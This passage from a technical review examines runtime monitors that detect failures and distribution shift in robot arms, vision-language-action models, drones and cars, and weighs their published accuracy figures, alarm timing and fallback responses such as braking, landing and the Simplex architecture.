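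The tests covered 2,000 simulated attempts at four tasks and 50 attempts by a real two-armed robot to fold a towel or wipe up a spill. In some simulated attempts, the researchers raised the camera by 10 cm partway through, as if someone had bumped it. For the real robot, they crumpled the towel, added a spatula, or replaced the white and grey towels from training with a green one.

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of successful attempts that cause no alarm, so a monitor no better than chance gets 50%. FAIL-Detect reached about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. A monitor with a balanced accuracy of 75% might miss a quarter of failures and interrupt a quarter of successes. These figures are optimistic because they average the best result among several candidate scores in each case, whereas an engineer would have to choose one score beforehand.

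The alarms often came at the moment of failure, such as when a square slipped from the gripper or a second fold failed. On average, the fastest scores raised an alarm before a successful attempt would normally have finished. In simulation, STAC nearly always raised its alarm later than that, which is too late to be practical, possibly because its running total can never fall. A failed attempt that runs to the time limit keeps adding to the total, and may cross the threshold partly because it has lasted longer than a success.

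The two teams also disagree about how much computation STAC needs. Agia and colleagues call it negligible, but Xu and colleagues measured 1.45 seconds per step when STAC sampled 256 plans, compared with 0.03 to 0.04 seconds for logpZO. Xu and colleagues left STAC out of the tests on the real robot because it was too slow. STAC's speed depends on the policy and the processor, so engineers would need to measure it on their own robot.

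FAIL-Detect's guarantee also covers only false alarms, and tests on a real robot showed how easily it can stop applying when conditions change. When the researchers set the threshold using successes in familiar conditions, most of the scores performed worse after the towel or its starting position changed, and some flagged nearly every successful attempt. Thresholds based on successes in the changed conditions worked better, but a robot in a new home has no record of such successes. Xu and colleagues suggest that some flagged successes deserved an alarm because the robot had moved slowly or jerkily. If so, the alarms could be useful for maintenance but would still interrupt tasks that the robot was about to complete.

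### Signals inside vision-language-action models

A *vision-language-action* (VLA) model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the pot on the stove", and produces a robot's movements. Novelty is an even weaker sign of failure here, because the same model performs many tasks and the owner may have bought the robot to follow unfamiliar instructions. According to *SAFE* (2025), such models typically succeeded in 80% to 90% of attempts at familiar tasks and 30% to 60% of attempts at new ones.

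SAFE trains a small network to recognise failure from the VLA model's internal features. In simulation, features from failed attempts at different tasks tended to fall in the same region. For example, one robot began normally, but its features moved into this region after it dropped a pot. One version of the monitor gives each step a value between 0 and 1 and adds up these values over the attempt. Training requires both successful and failed attempts, but people only need to label whether each attempt succeeded, not when it went wrong.

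The simulated tests used three families of VLA models. These are average AUROCs, with tasks divided into those the monitor had trained on and those it had not:

| Signal | Training tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Highest uncertainty in the model's output | 56% | 62% |
| Mahalanobis distance between features | 80% | 67% |
| Best other feature distance | 81% | 74% |
| SAFE, adding values over time | 81% | 78% |

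The first row covers only the two models for which the researchers could compute it. SAFE was best on average for new tasks, but with one model STAC reached 85% and both versions of SAFE scored lower, even though STAC used only ten sampled plans instead of 256. Sampling ten plans made the VLA models 1.5 to 2.2 times slower, whereas SAFE added less than a millisecond.

The researchers then collected 30 successful and 30 failed attempts at each of 13 tasks on a real robot arm. They kept three tasks for testing and used the other ten, with 300 failures, to develop the monitor. SAFE again had the highest AUROC, although a simple feature-distance method scored almost as high as one version of it. In the examples shown, alarms came after the robot froze or an object slipped from its gripper. In simulation, SAFE sometimes raised an alarm before the moment when a person judged that the attempt had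 failed or needed help.

Like the other two monitors, SAFE limits the rate of false alarms but not the rate of missed failures. It sets its alarm threshold using successful attempts at familiar tasks, so the limit is not strictly guaranteed for new tasks, which SAFE is mainly designed to monitor. Even if a 5% limit held, an arm that would otherwise complete 200 attempts an hour could stop needlessly during ten of them.

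By contrast, Farid and colleagues offer statistical limits on both false alarms and misses, but their task-driven test judges only sets of completed trials.

In 2026, researchers tried to reduce SAFE's need for examples of failures and its sensitivity to new conditions. *SAFECAST* (2026) adds training examples with altered scenes and instructions, and reports more reliable detection than SAFE when the scene or instructions change. A version trained in simulation and calibrated on a real robot outperformed one trained on real attempts, which are more expensive to collect.

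*Progress Probes P²* (2026) needs no examples of failure. It uses the VLA model's internal features to estimate how far the task has advanced, and raises an alarm when progress falls behind that of a normal attempt. In simulation, it had a higher AUROC than SAFE. On a real robot, it reached 87% when stacking blocks and 81% when stacking utensils, the best results on those tasks. It did worse on a task with coffee beans, where a failure may occupy only a small part of the image. The paper suggests that the VLA model's features may hardly change in such cases, which would limit any monitor that depends on them.

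### A dropped load or a worn motor

A change of load can make a learned model of a robot's movement inaccurate, much as worn motors do in the earlier example of concept shift. Suppose a 2 kg robot drops a 1 kg load it was carrying. The same force now accelerates the robot 1.5 times as much. A model that averages its last 100 measurements will have corrected only half the error 50 measurements after the drop.

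*ARCADE* (2025) describes a controller designed for this problem and includes a test in which a machine drops its load partway along a route. Its model adds a learned correction to ordinary equations of motion:

predicted next state = f(x, u) + θz

Here x is the current state, u is the command, z is a short list of features that a trained network computes from them, and θ contains weights that the controller updates as the machine moves. The method estimates whether each prediction error is likely to be noise, gradual drift or a sudden change. After a sudden change, it can give less weight to measurements that no longer apply. The detector therefore improves the model used for planning without first stopping the machine.

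Other robots have used prediction errors only as a warning. *Out of Distribution Detection via Domain-Informed Gaussian Process State Space Models* (2023) trained a monitor while a four-legged Go1 robot walked around a circle 3 metres across on flat ground, then tested it on flat ground, on rocks and while someone poked the robot. The monitor consistently accepted conditions close to those of training. The walking controller was the same in every test, so the experiment did not show whether a warning could prevent a fall.

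Contact forces can reveal a problem that a camera misses. When a robot arm inserts a part into a tight hole, a jammed part can look almost the same as one sliding into place, but the force on the gripper should differ. For this task, *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) uses the difference between the force the policy predicts and the force a sensor measures.

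Tests of these monitors can mislead because prediction errors change during ordinary operation. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that errors typically rise late in a task, especially around contact. If researchers introduce a motor fault halfway through and compare scores before and after, the monitor may appear to detect a fault that had no effect. A fair test compares the same stage of the task with and without the fault, so that the ordinary rise cancels out.

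### What happened after the alarm

In five of these studies, the monitor's signal changed what the machine did: Richter and Roy's navigation experiment, GONet, SCALE, ARCADE, and a 2026 system called RoboMonitor. In the main tests of Sentinel, FAIL-Detect, SAFE and the Go1 monitor, researchers compared alarms or scores with the known outcome or condition. Sentinel is designed to stop the robot after an alarm, but its test did not measure whether stopping or retrying would have saved the task.

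*RoboMonitor* (2026) gives the clearest counts of what followed an alarm. Its monitor tracks the progress of a task and starts a prepared recovery action when it detects a failure:

| Test | Attempts | Failures | Detected | Recovered | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting a toolbox, simulated | 40 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 39 |
| Packing reels, real robot | 40 | 18 | 15 | 13 | 35 |

Each check took about 0.2 seconds. The real robot recovered from 13 of its 18 failures, and the other five match the five attempts it did not complete. If each failure had ended a separate attempt, the robot would have completed only 22 attempts without the monitor. The study did not test the robot without the monitor, so the gain is an estimate. The monitor started no needless recoveries in either test, but seeing none in 40 attempts is still consistent with a rate of up to about 7% per attempt. The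 recovery actions were written for failures that the designers expected, so the test provides little evidence about entirely new ones.

False alarms are harder to count when an alarm triggers an intervention. If a robot holding a glass stops, nobody sees whether it would have dropped the glass. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that an alarm is not false just because an intervention prevented the failure. Researchers therefore need independent evidence of what would have happened, such as a simulation that continues from the same moment without the intervention.

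*RESCUE* (2026) makes this kind of comparison by trying different interventions at different points in an attempt. It tests whether acting on the alarm lowers the expected cost of completing the task, given the failure rate and the cost of each intervention. It also compares when the alarm is raised with the period in which recovery is still possible. A robot that misses its grasp can usually try again, but an alarm raised after a glass has fallen off the table is too late, however accurate it is. The available time also depends on what the robot can do, which is one reason some planners keep a recovery route open throughout the task.

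## What tests on drones have found

Researchers have tested most drone monitors on stored aerial images or in simulators. In one study, a monitor that caught more errors made the drone's landings less safe. In another, between 11% and 36% of unsafe flights had no visible warning.

### Two risks on an inspection flight

A drone that inspects power lines may use one learned model to fly and another to find defects in its photographs, and distribution shift can affect either. Low sun may cause errors in the flight model, and the drone may then hit a cable within seconds. If the line has a type of insulator that was missing from the defect model's training data, the drone may fly well but classify a broken insulator as sound, and the mistake may go unnoticed until the insulator fails.

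*Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* rates drone crashes on a five-point severity scale. Hitting a building, bridge or power line scores 3, injuring people on the ground scores 4, and causing a road accident scores 5. The paper's example is a 7 kg delivery drone, which would hit the ground at about 175 km/h if it fell from 120 metres.

A defect that a drone misses can distort later estimates of a turbine's reliability. *Online Dynamic Reliability Evaluation of Wind Turbines based on Drone-assisted Monitoring* (Kabir, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2022) calculated how a drone's observations would change the estimated probability that a turbine's blade system fails. If the drone saw no fatigue or erosion but found a crack in the hub surface, the probability was 0.107%. If it found no crack either, the probability was 0.017%. A defect model that overlooked the crack would therefore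 reduce the estimate to about a sixth of what it should be. The failure rates were hypothetical, so the example shows how a missed defect affects the estimate, but not how large the error would be on a real turbine.

The obstacle-avoidance model and the defect model need separate monitors. The first monitor has to respond before the drone reaches an obstacle, whereas an alarm from the second is useful at any time before engineers rely on the results. An image may also be acceptable for one model and not the other, since slight blur could erase a hairline crack without affecting obstacle avoidance. *From Pixels to Semantics* (Farahani, Hossein Motlagh and colleagues, 2026) points out that cracks and corrosion often fill only a small part of the frame.

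### Few tests on inspection drones

Published tests of shift monitors on inspection flights are rare. In the closest proposal, by Kabir and colleagues, drones photograph a turbine's blades and send the images ashore, where a network looks for damage. SafeML, the window-based method described earlier, checks the new images. Depending on the resulting confidence, the system issues its report, has the drone take more pictures of the same area, or refers the blade to maintenance staff for inspection. The researchers had no data from a real turbine, and their worked example starts from assumed observations, so it does not test SafeML.

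Such a monitor would have more time than one on a car, but its time would still be limited. A blade inspection takes 60 to 90 minutes, during which the turbine has to stand still. Taking extra pictures is much easier while the drone is there than after it has left, so the monitor should produce its result during the visit.

An alarm is also harder to interpret when a drone is inspecting for damage. *BladeNet*, the method in *Semi-Supervised Surface Anomaly Detection of Composite Wind Turbine Blades From Drone Imagery* (2021), learns from images of healthy blades and treats departures from them as damage. A shift monitor also looks for unusual images, so it could flag a cracked blade. If it discarded every unfamiliar image, as the runway monitor did, it could throw away images of the damage inspectors were looking for. Sending those images to a person would be safer.

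Field tests of inspection drones have concentrated on tasks other than monitoring distribution shift. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated UAV-based Wind Turbine Blade Inspection*, made over 120 flights at five wind farms to test how their drone estimates the angle of a stopped blade and adjusts the camera's exposure. *Autonomous Inspection of Power Line Insulators with UAV* (2026) reports how precisely a drone located the insulators on a transmission tower without a map of the tower. The University of York's *Safe Airframe Inspection using Multiple UAVs (SAFEMUV)* project uses simulation to search for scenarios that cause trouble for teams of drones inspecting aircraft.

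Farahani and colleagues ran a bridge inspection system on the kind of computer a drone can carry. They measured its speed and energy use but not how it responded to unfamiliar bridges, and they list generalisation across types of structure as a remaining challenge. They also describe an earlier system that filters out blurred and degraded photographs before looking for damage. This filter is a simple input monitor, but it would accept a sharp photograph of a structure unlike any in the defect model's training data.

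Published accuracy figures also give little idea of how a defect model would perform at a new site. *Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (2026) reports that earlier power line studies measured accuracy on their own splits of the data. Many studies also rely on private collections with few labelled defects, according to *Synthetic Defect Image Generation for Power Line Insulator Inspection* (2026). Some wind turbine researchers used images cropped to the defect, and *A Novel Approach for Defect Detection of Wind Turbine Blade* (2024) warns that ignoring the background may hinder detection from a drone. For bridges, *Robust Lightweight Crack Classification for Real-Time UAV Bridge Inspection* (2026) still lists faint cracks and degraded images among the main difficulties.

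Tests on search drones, landing systems and simulated flights show how similar monitors behave, but they are only indirect evidence about inspection because the images and consequences are different.

### A search drone that flew lower

*Multi-Partner Project* (Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues, 2025) describes a search-and-rescue trial from SESAME, a European Union project on dependable teams of robots. Three drones scanned an area, and a small neural network searched their camera images for people. SafeML ran alongside two other monitors. DeepKnowledge examined activity inside the network, and SINADRA estimated the risk that the drones had missed someone.

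Nikolaou and colleagues set an uncertainty limit of 90%. At the higher of two altitudes, the monitors' output exceeded this limit, and the system selected a descent. At the lower altitude, the uncertainty fell to about 75%, and the researchers report a search accuracy of 99.8%.

This is one of the few trials in which a shift monitor influenced a drone's flight plan, but its results are hard to assess. The paper gives no accuracy at the higher altitude, so the size of the improvement is unknown. It also omits the number of images, the two altitudes, and whether the result came from the project's simulations or its field flights. Because the three monitors worked together, the result cannot be credited to SafeML.

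Accuracy is also a poor measure for a search. If one image in 500 shows a person, a detector that never reports anyone is right 99.8% of the time. Recall would be more informative, because it is the share of people the drone found. If a system is 75% uncertain and 99.8% accurate, its uncertainty figure is clearly not the chance of an error, so an operator would have to learn from experience what a given value implies.

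Flying lower shows each person in more detail, whether or not the drone has a monitor, but each image covers less ground. At half the height, the same camera captures a quarter of the area. A useful comparison would therefore include a drone that always flies low. The monitor would be worthwhile if a drone using it found as many people in less time by descending only where necessary.

The trial's other main result, an availability of 91%, comes from a monitor that estimates the probability of a mechanical or electrical failure, and is unrelated to distribution shift. When its battery charge dropped suddenly from 80% to 40%, a drone without the monitor went back for a replacement, which gave an availability of 80%. After the same drop, a drone with the monitor carried on and finished its mission at about the time the estimated probability of failure reached the limit of 90%. It saved time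 by flying with a failing battery, so the higher availability is hard to count as a gain in safety.

### Detecting a new source of aerial images

In November 2026, Almansour and Tonguz measured how much harm a shift does and how well standard software detects it. They trained three networks to classify aerial scenes from one dataset, then tested them on two others that different teams had collected. They kept only the classes the datasets shared, so the networks did not face new kinds of scene.

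Accuracy fell by 4.55 to 13.84 percentage points. ResNet-18, the smallest network, lost the most, dropping from 98.2% to 84.4% on one of the new datasets. ViT-B/16, a larger network of a different design, lost the least, dropping from 97.9% to 93.3% on the other. The same change of data can therefore affect one model much more than another, but a monitor that only compares images would give the same warning for both.

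The researchers then applied window tests from two free software libraries, with 16, 32 or 64 images in each window. Larger windows generally helped, but the choice of test also mattered. The Cramér-von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between two ECDFs where the KS test takes only the largest gap, detected most shifts even with 16 images. A test based on the Hellinger distance, another measure of how distributions differ, detected few shifts with small windows and more with larger ones. The rankings also changed with the network and the dataset, so engineers cannot assume that the best test in this study will be the best for their own system.

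The study reports these detection rates without a false alarm rate on unshifted windows. A test that raised an alarm on every window would score 100% on the study's measure, so the high rates are hard to interpret.

Monitors that scored each image separately did much worse. These are the results for ResNet-18 on the dataset where it lost the most accuracy:

| Score | AUROC | False positives at 95% true positives | Time per image |
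|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 72% | 83% | 0.2 ms |
| Highest logit | 73% | 83% | 0.1 ms |
| Mahalanobis distance | 77% | 85% | 3.7 ms |
| NCI, a feature-based score | 73% | 88% | 0.7 ms |
| ReAct, an activation-based score | 73% | 84% | 0.7 ms |
| ASH, an activation-based score | 71% | 85% | 1.0 ms |

Mahalanobis distance had the best AUROC but was the slowest, and at the 95% setting it did slightly worse than the plain softmax score. At that setting, any of the six scores would misclassify more than 80% of the images in one of the two groups. A drone could not use any of these scores to decide whether to trust a single photograph.

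The times in the table exclude the network's processing, and those for window tests also exclude the wait for the window to fill. Almansour and Tonguz left out the wait because it depends on the drone and the task, but it could easily be the longest part of the delay. A mapping drone that takes a picture every two seconds and flies at 10 metres per second would need 32 seconds to collect 16 images, covering 320 metres, and over two minutes to collect 64. Overlapping pictures of the same field would also provide less evidence than the separate scenes in the test.

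The researchers ran the software on a data-centre graphics processor with 62 GB of system memory, so a small drone would probably take longer. They also acknowledge that switching datasets changes several things at once. The study shows that a window test can detect a change of image source, but not whether it would detect fog, a new season or a dirty lens.

### When higher recall made landings less safe

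In 2022, Guerin and colleagues directly measured whether a drone with a monitor ends up somewhere safer, which detection rates alone cannot show. They studied the emergency landing system described earlier, in which the drone opens its parachute if the monitor rejects every site.

None of the monitors in this study is a distribution test. They check the network that labels the ground, without comparing images with a reference set:

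- *Local high definition* runs the network again on a full-resolution patch around the chosen site. Processing the whole image this way would take about a minute, so the main software works from a smaller copy.
- *Classification hierarchy* looks for ambiguous pixels. If a pixel could be either tree or person, the monitor accepts it, because the system considers both acceptable under a parachute. If it could be tree or road, the monitor rejects the site.
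- *Monte Carlo dropout*, described earlier, runs the network on the patch ten times and measures how much the answers vary.

The researchers used the correct labels to give each site a hazard score. A site containing any road, vehicle or building scored 1, and other sites scored between 0 and 0.5. The monitor's safety gain is the hazard it avoids:

safety gain = hazard of the site chosen without the monitor − hazard of the site chosen with it

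The formula printed in the paper subtracts in the opposite order, but its text and results treat a positive gain as an improvement. The tests used 70 images, first unaltered and then with five artificial faults. The table shows some of the results. The other two monitors always work on top of the high-definition check:

| Images | Monitor | Unsafe sites rejected | Safe sites rejected | Safety gain | Added time |
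|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | High definition | 81.6% | 10.5% | 0.144 | 2.1 s |
| Unaltered | With hierarchy | 89.6% | 18.7% | 0.122 | 2.5 s |
| Unaltered | With dropout | 81.6% | 10.7% | 0.148 | 34.5 s |
| Shifted pixels | High definition | 69.5% | 14.1% | 0.134 | 2.3 s |
| Shifted pixels | With hierarchy | 80.8% | 25.4% | 0.053 | 3.1 s |
| Shifted pixels | With dropout | 69.9% | 14.3% | 0.124 | 36.4 s |
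| Motion blur | High definition | 94.1% | 50.5% | 0.026 | 0.6 s |

On images with shifted pixels, the hierarchy raised recall from 69.5% to 80.8% but cut the safety gain by more than half. It also rejected far more safe sites. Each needless rejection pushes the drone towards a lower-ranked site or, if none is left, towards an unplanned descent onto whatever is below. The difference in safety gain is uncertain because the test used so few images. One landing can change the total by at most 1, so as few as six images could account for the whole difference.

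Dropout hardly changed the choice of site but added about half a minute, which a drone with a failing motor may not have. Guerin and colleagues suspect that dropout helped so little because it applies to only two of the network's layers.

The results for motion blur are the most worrying. On unaltered images, the software without a monitor reduced the hazard by 0.502 compared with opening the parachute on the spot. Blur cut this benefit to 0.321, and the high-definition monitor recovered only 0.026 of the loss, although it rejected 94% of unsafe sites. In fog, the benefit fell to 0.327 and the monitor added 0.099. Blur and fog did the most damage, and in both the monitor added less safety than it did on unaltered images. The monitor probably helped so little with blur partly because a full-resolution patch of a blurred photograph is still blurred.

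### Warnings from the way a drone flies

A monitor can also track the drone's behaviour instead of its images. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor called Superialist that detects hesitation, meaning unsteady or contradictory instructions from the obstacle avoidance software. It uses only the heading the software requests. The simulated drone has a single forward-facing camera, so it has to turn to look around, and repeated turning suggests that it cannot find a way through.

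Superialist applies an autoencoder to five-second windows of a drone's headings. The researchers trained it on parts of flights in which the drone stayed more than three metres from any obstacle for the next 50 seconds. Because ordinary turns also cause brief peaks in the reconstruction error, the monitor averages the error over four overlapping windows, or 12.5 seconds of flight, before comparing it with a threshold.

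The researchers tested Superialist on two sets of simulated flights between box-shaped obstacles, which another program had placed to make the course difficult. Three of the researchers examined each flight and voted on whether it was unsafe and whether the drone had hesitated. A flight was unsafe if the drone came within a metre of an obstacle, or within three metres on a path that looked likely to end in a collision.

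| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 189 | 542 |
| Unsafe flights | 25 | 138 |
| Unsafe flights without visible hesitation | 9 (36%) | 15 (11%) |
| Unsafe flights that Superialist missed | 12 (48%) | 18 (13%) |
| Safe flights with a false alarm | 17 (10%) | 42 (10%) |
| Share of alarms followed by danger | 43% | 74% |

In up to 36% of unsafe flights, the drone flew into danger without hesitating, so even a perfect detector of hesitation would have missed them. Many other drones hesitated and then found a safe route. Superialist detected hesitation well, catching 84% of hesitant flights in the first set and 93% in the second. Its weakness as a safety monitor comes mostly from the loose connection between hesitation and danger. Khatiri and colleagues suggest adding information from inside the planning software.

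The percentages are less certain than they would be if each of the 189 flights had used a different course. The researchers tested only 21 arrangements of obstacles and repeated each one nine or ten times. None of the flights involved wind or moving obstacles.

When Superialist raised an alarm, the first warning came an average of 50 seconds before the drone got within a metre of an obstacle in the first set and 42 seconds before in the second. The drone was then still about 3.5 metres away, so it must have spent most of that time hovering or turning. The warning time would be much shorter for a drone flying at speed. The averages exclude dangerous flights in which Superialist gave no warning.

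The flights lasted about two minutes on average, so a false alarm in one of every ten safe flights comes to about three an hour for each drone. Khatiri and colleagues mention that one pilot may supervise up to 20 drones at a time. At that rate, a pilot supervising 20 drones would get a false alarm about once a minute, although ordinary routes should be easier than these courses.

### Detecting wind and mechanical faults

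Tan, Minn and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones*, monitored more of the drone's flight data, including its speed, angles, throttle and sensor readings. Their system, RADD, combines 44 rules with five statistical models. Most of the rules, such as the range of throttle values to expect during take-off, were learned from normal flight logs. RADD raises an alarm if the drone breaks a rule or if most of the models classify a log entry as unusual.

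The researchers added faults to simulated missions and counted how many of the affected log entries each part flagged:

| Condition | Rules | Models' vote | RADD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind too strong to finish the mission | 99.4% | 75.1% | 99.4% |
| Lighter wind, mission finished | 96.9% | 1.2% | 96.9% |
| Motors limited to 70% of capacity | 28.1% | 64.3% | 68.1% |
| Roll sensor stuck at its maximum | 100% | 100% | 100% |
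| Barometer reading stuck at zero | 100% | 2.5% | 100% |
| Engine shut off in flight | 98.6% | 91.9% | 98.6% |
| Normal flight (false alarms) | 2.3% | 0.6% | 2.3% |

RADD's detection rate of 93.84% is an average across the six faults. Several were easy to detect, such as a roll sensor stuck at its maximum, whose readings would mean the drone was flying upside down. The limited motors are the most relevant case for distribution shift because they resemble the worn motors in the earlier example of concept shift. RADD detected this fault least often because the shift was too mild to break most of the rules.

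RADD did far better than DronLomaly, an earlier detector that uses a neural network to predict the drone's next readings. At its most sensitive setting, DronLomaly flagged 37% of entries with limited motors and 38% of entries from normal flights, so it could not distinguish this fault from normal flight.

Tan and colleagues do not report how many unsafe flights had no warning, so their results cannot be compared directly with Superialist's. Their method missed 32% of the entries with limited motors, but a motor fault lasts for many entries and one alarm may be enough, so the share of faults missed may be lower. A normal flight also has many entries, so a 2.3% false alarm rate per entry could mean an alarm on every normal flight. Most false alarms were isolated entries, and the researchers suggest alerting the operator only after several flagged entries in a row. This would make the alarms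 more useful but also delay them.

RADD needs about 1.3 seconds to check one entry on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer that can control a drone. If the drone recorded ten entries a second, RADD could check only one in 13. One of its five models, OPTICS, takes nearly all of this time. The rules take almost no time, and a simpler model, k-means, takes about a hundredth of a second. K-means alone flagged 60% of the entries with limited motors and gave no false alarms on the normal flight. Combining k-means with the rules might therefore preserve most of RADD's performance in a small fraction of the time, but engineers would need to confirm this on new flights.

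The rules also help the operator identify what is wrong. A pilot who knows that the barometer has failed can respond more sensibly than one who knows only that something is unusual. The researchers showed faulty flights to 20 computer science students. With RADD's list of broken rules, 18 of them identified the fault, compared with three who used the raw data.

### Glare and camera blackouts

Some recent systems use signs of poor sensing to plan the flight instead of just raising an alarm. *DroneDiffusion* (Valuev, Zhura and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to mark the parts of a camera image affected by lens flare, overexposure or reflections. A planner then favors paths through the clearer parts. The average reliability along its paths, according to the model's own scores, was 0.71, compared with 0.63 for a planner that considered only the shape of the surroundings.

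The planner's collision rate also fell from 14.7% to 7.8%, but this drop came from a separate step that pushes each path away from nearby obstacles. Valuev and colleagues trained the system in simulation and then flew it on a real drone without further training. Their results show that a drone can avoid areas where its camera is unreliable, but not that doing so prevents crashes.

If the camera fails completely, the drone can't steer toward a clearer part of the image. *Portable Active Recovery under Timed and Position-Dependent Visual Outages* (2026) describes a method for drones that lose their camera images for several seconds. The drone brakes and briefly retraces its path, which adds about 9 to 14 seconds to the flight. Retracing could cause a collision, so the method still needs onboard obstacle avoidance. It also still needs to be tested on physical drones.

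## Designing the response to an alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if a safe action is still possible when it comes, which depends largely on how much time and distance remain. Sinha and colleagues warned in 2022 that a fallback can create hazards of its own, for example if a drone with limited sensing lands on a busy road. They described certifying a monitor together with its fallback as an understudied problem.

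### The time budget

Suppose a car travels at speed *v*, starts braking *t* seconds after a hazard appears, and slows at a rate *a*. The distance it needs to stop is

distance = v·t + v² / 2a

A car moving at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) travels 80 metres while a window test collects the 3.2 seconds of data it needs. Braking at 4 metres per second squared takes another 78 metres, so the car needs 158 metres to stop. With a monitor that raises its alarm after 0.1 seconds, the car would stop in about 81 metres.

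If the hazard is a stationary obstacle that comes into view 100 metres ahead, the car with the fast monitor stops 19 metres short of it. The car with the slow monitor has only 20 metres left when it starts to brake, and hits the obstacle at about 78 km/h. Braking harder, at 7 metres per second squared, would reduce the impact speed only to about 67 km/h.

The same formula shows how long the car can wait before braking. Braking at the gentler rate takes 78 of the 100 metres, and the car covers the other 22 in 0.9 seconds. In that time the system has to capture the image, compute the score, choose a response and apply the brakes.

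A slow monitor is still useful if the car is already driving slowly. With a 3.2-second delay, the car can stop within 100 metres from any speed up to about 66 km/h. A window test that detects fog could therefore lower the speed limit for the rest of the trip, while a faster check handles individual obstacles.

### Choosing a response

Every response has conditions in which it is itself dangerous:

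| Response | What it requires | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Enough distance for a lower speed to help | Fast traffic is close behind, or the car is crossing a railway |
| Gather more data | Time before the machine reaches the hazard | The machine has to move closer to people or cables to get the data |
| Switch to another sensor or a simpler controller | A substitute that still works in the new conditions | The substitute misses hazards that the original could detect |
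| Ask a person | A working connection and someone ready to act | The machine reaches the hazard before the answer comes |
| Stop | Room to brake and a safe place to stand | The car is in a live lane, or a robot arm is holding something hot near a person |
| Land | Clear ground within reach | A crowd, a road or open water lies below |

Slowing down is usually the mildest response. Halving the speed from 25 to 12.5 metres per second cuts the braking distance from 78 metres to 20 and gives every other check more time. But the normal software stays in control, so the car may still drive into an obstacle that the software never detects.

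A machine often has to move to gather more data, as the SESAME search drone did when it flew lower. But a drone that descends has less height in which to recover from a fault.

A person can judge situations that the machine can't, but may be unable to respond. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn and so could not have responded to a warning. The F-16 fell more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. A remote assistant, as used by commercial driverless fleets, needs time to understand the scene before helping. A car at 25 metres per second covers 250 metres in ten seconds, so it should already be slowing down when it requests help.

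A car that stops in a live lane depends on the drivers behind it to stop in time. A driver who approaches at 25 metres per second, reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs about 116 metres to stop. If the car stops just past a bend, where following drivers can see only 60 metres ahead, it could cause the kind of collision that the monitor was meant to prevent.

A drone can stop by hovering, but it needs to know its position to stay in place. In a simulation from *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, wind could push an uncontrolled drone sideways at about 0.33 metres per second, or about 20 metres per minute.

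The best response depends on where the machine is. The same alarm might justify an immediate stop in a car park but a slower drive to the next exit on a motorway.

### The Simplex architecture

Software that checks a controller during operation and overrides it when necessary is known as *run-time assurance*. Its best-known design is the *Simplex architecture*. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which applies it to deep learning, cites a 1998 paper on using it to upgrade control software safely while a system runs. Hobbs and colleagues describe these parts:

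- The *primary controller* performs well, but engineers may not have fully verified it. A neural network can fill this role.
- The *backup controller* has a verified ability to keep the machine safe.
- The *monitor* watches for an imminent violation of a safety limit.
- The *switch* gives control to the backup when the monitor detects one.

The car has to switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. Suppose the backup brakes at 4 metres per second squared and the monitor checks the distance ahead every 0.1 seconds. A car at 25 metres per second must then switch when an obstacle is about 81 metres away, plus a margin for acceleration and measurement error. However badly the neural network drives, the car will not hit a stationary obstacle if the distance measurement is right and the brakes work.

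This monitor does not test for distribution shift, so it would ignore an unfamiliar scene on an empty road but intervene in a familiar one if the car came too close to something. A shift monitor can cover a different risk, that the distance measurement itself has become unreliable. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a version of Simplex that allows for both risks by letting the learned controller act only while its safety conditions, and the assumptions behind them, hold.

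Verifying the backup in advance can be difficult. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace this step with checks during operation, so the backup can be a neural network too. They prove that the architecture is safe. In one case study, it prevented collisions within groups of F-16 aircraft even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. Such checks must predict where a command will lead, so they depend on an accurate model of the machine and its surroundings.

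### The aircraft taxiing trials

Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a Simplex design for an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centreline of a runway or taxiway. A neural network estimates the position of the line, and the steering follows this estimate. Three monitors independently estimate how far the aircraft has strayed:

- The GPS monitor adds up velocity measurements from satellite navigation. The system prefers this estimate when it is available.
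- The vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over when GPS is unavailable or less accurate.
- The inertial monitor adds up acceleration measurements. The system uses it only when the other two are unavailable.

A *contingency manager* takes the best available estimate, predicts where the aircraft would come to rest, and commands normal speed, slow speed or a halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, which avoids some needless stops on the runway. The researchers generated the contingency manager from a formal specification, with a proof that it follows it.

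The design also includes an OOD detector, which helps decide when the aircraft can resume normal speed after slowing or halting. The decision to intervene is based on the aircraft's position, so an unfamiliar image does not stop an aircraft that is on the centreline.

The researchers deliberately used poorly trained networks. At 4 p.m. they ran one trained only on morning images, and at noon they ran another trained only on afternoon images. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer doesn't report how many runs there were or how often the aircraft stopped needlessly, so the trials show that the design can work, but not how reliably. The demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, according to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing has since demonstrated automated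 taxiing on a Cessna Caravan in a project with European regulators.

Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. Taxiing is a favourable case because GPS can measure the aircraft's position without a neural network, but a car has no comparably simple instrument to identify whether a shape at the roadside is a child.

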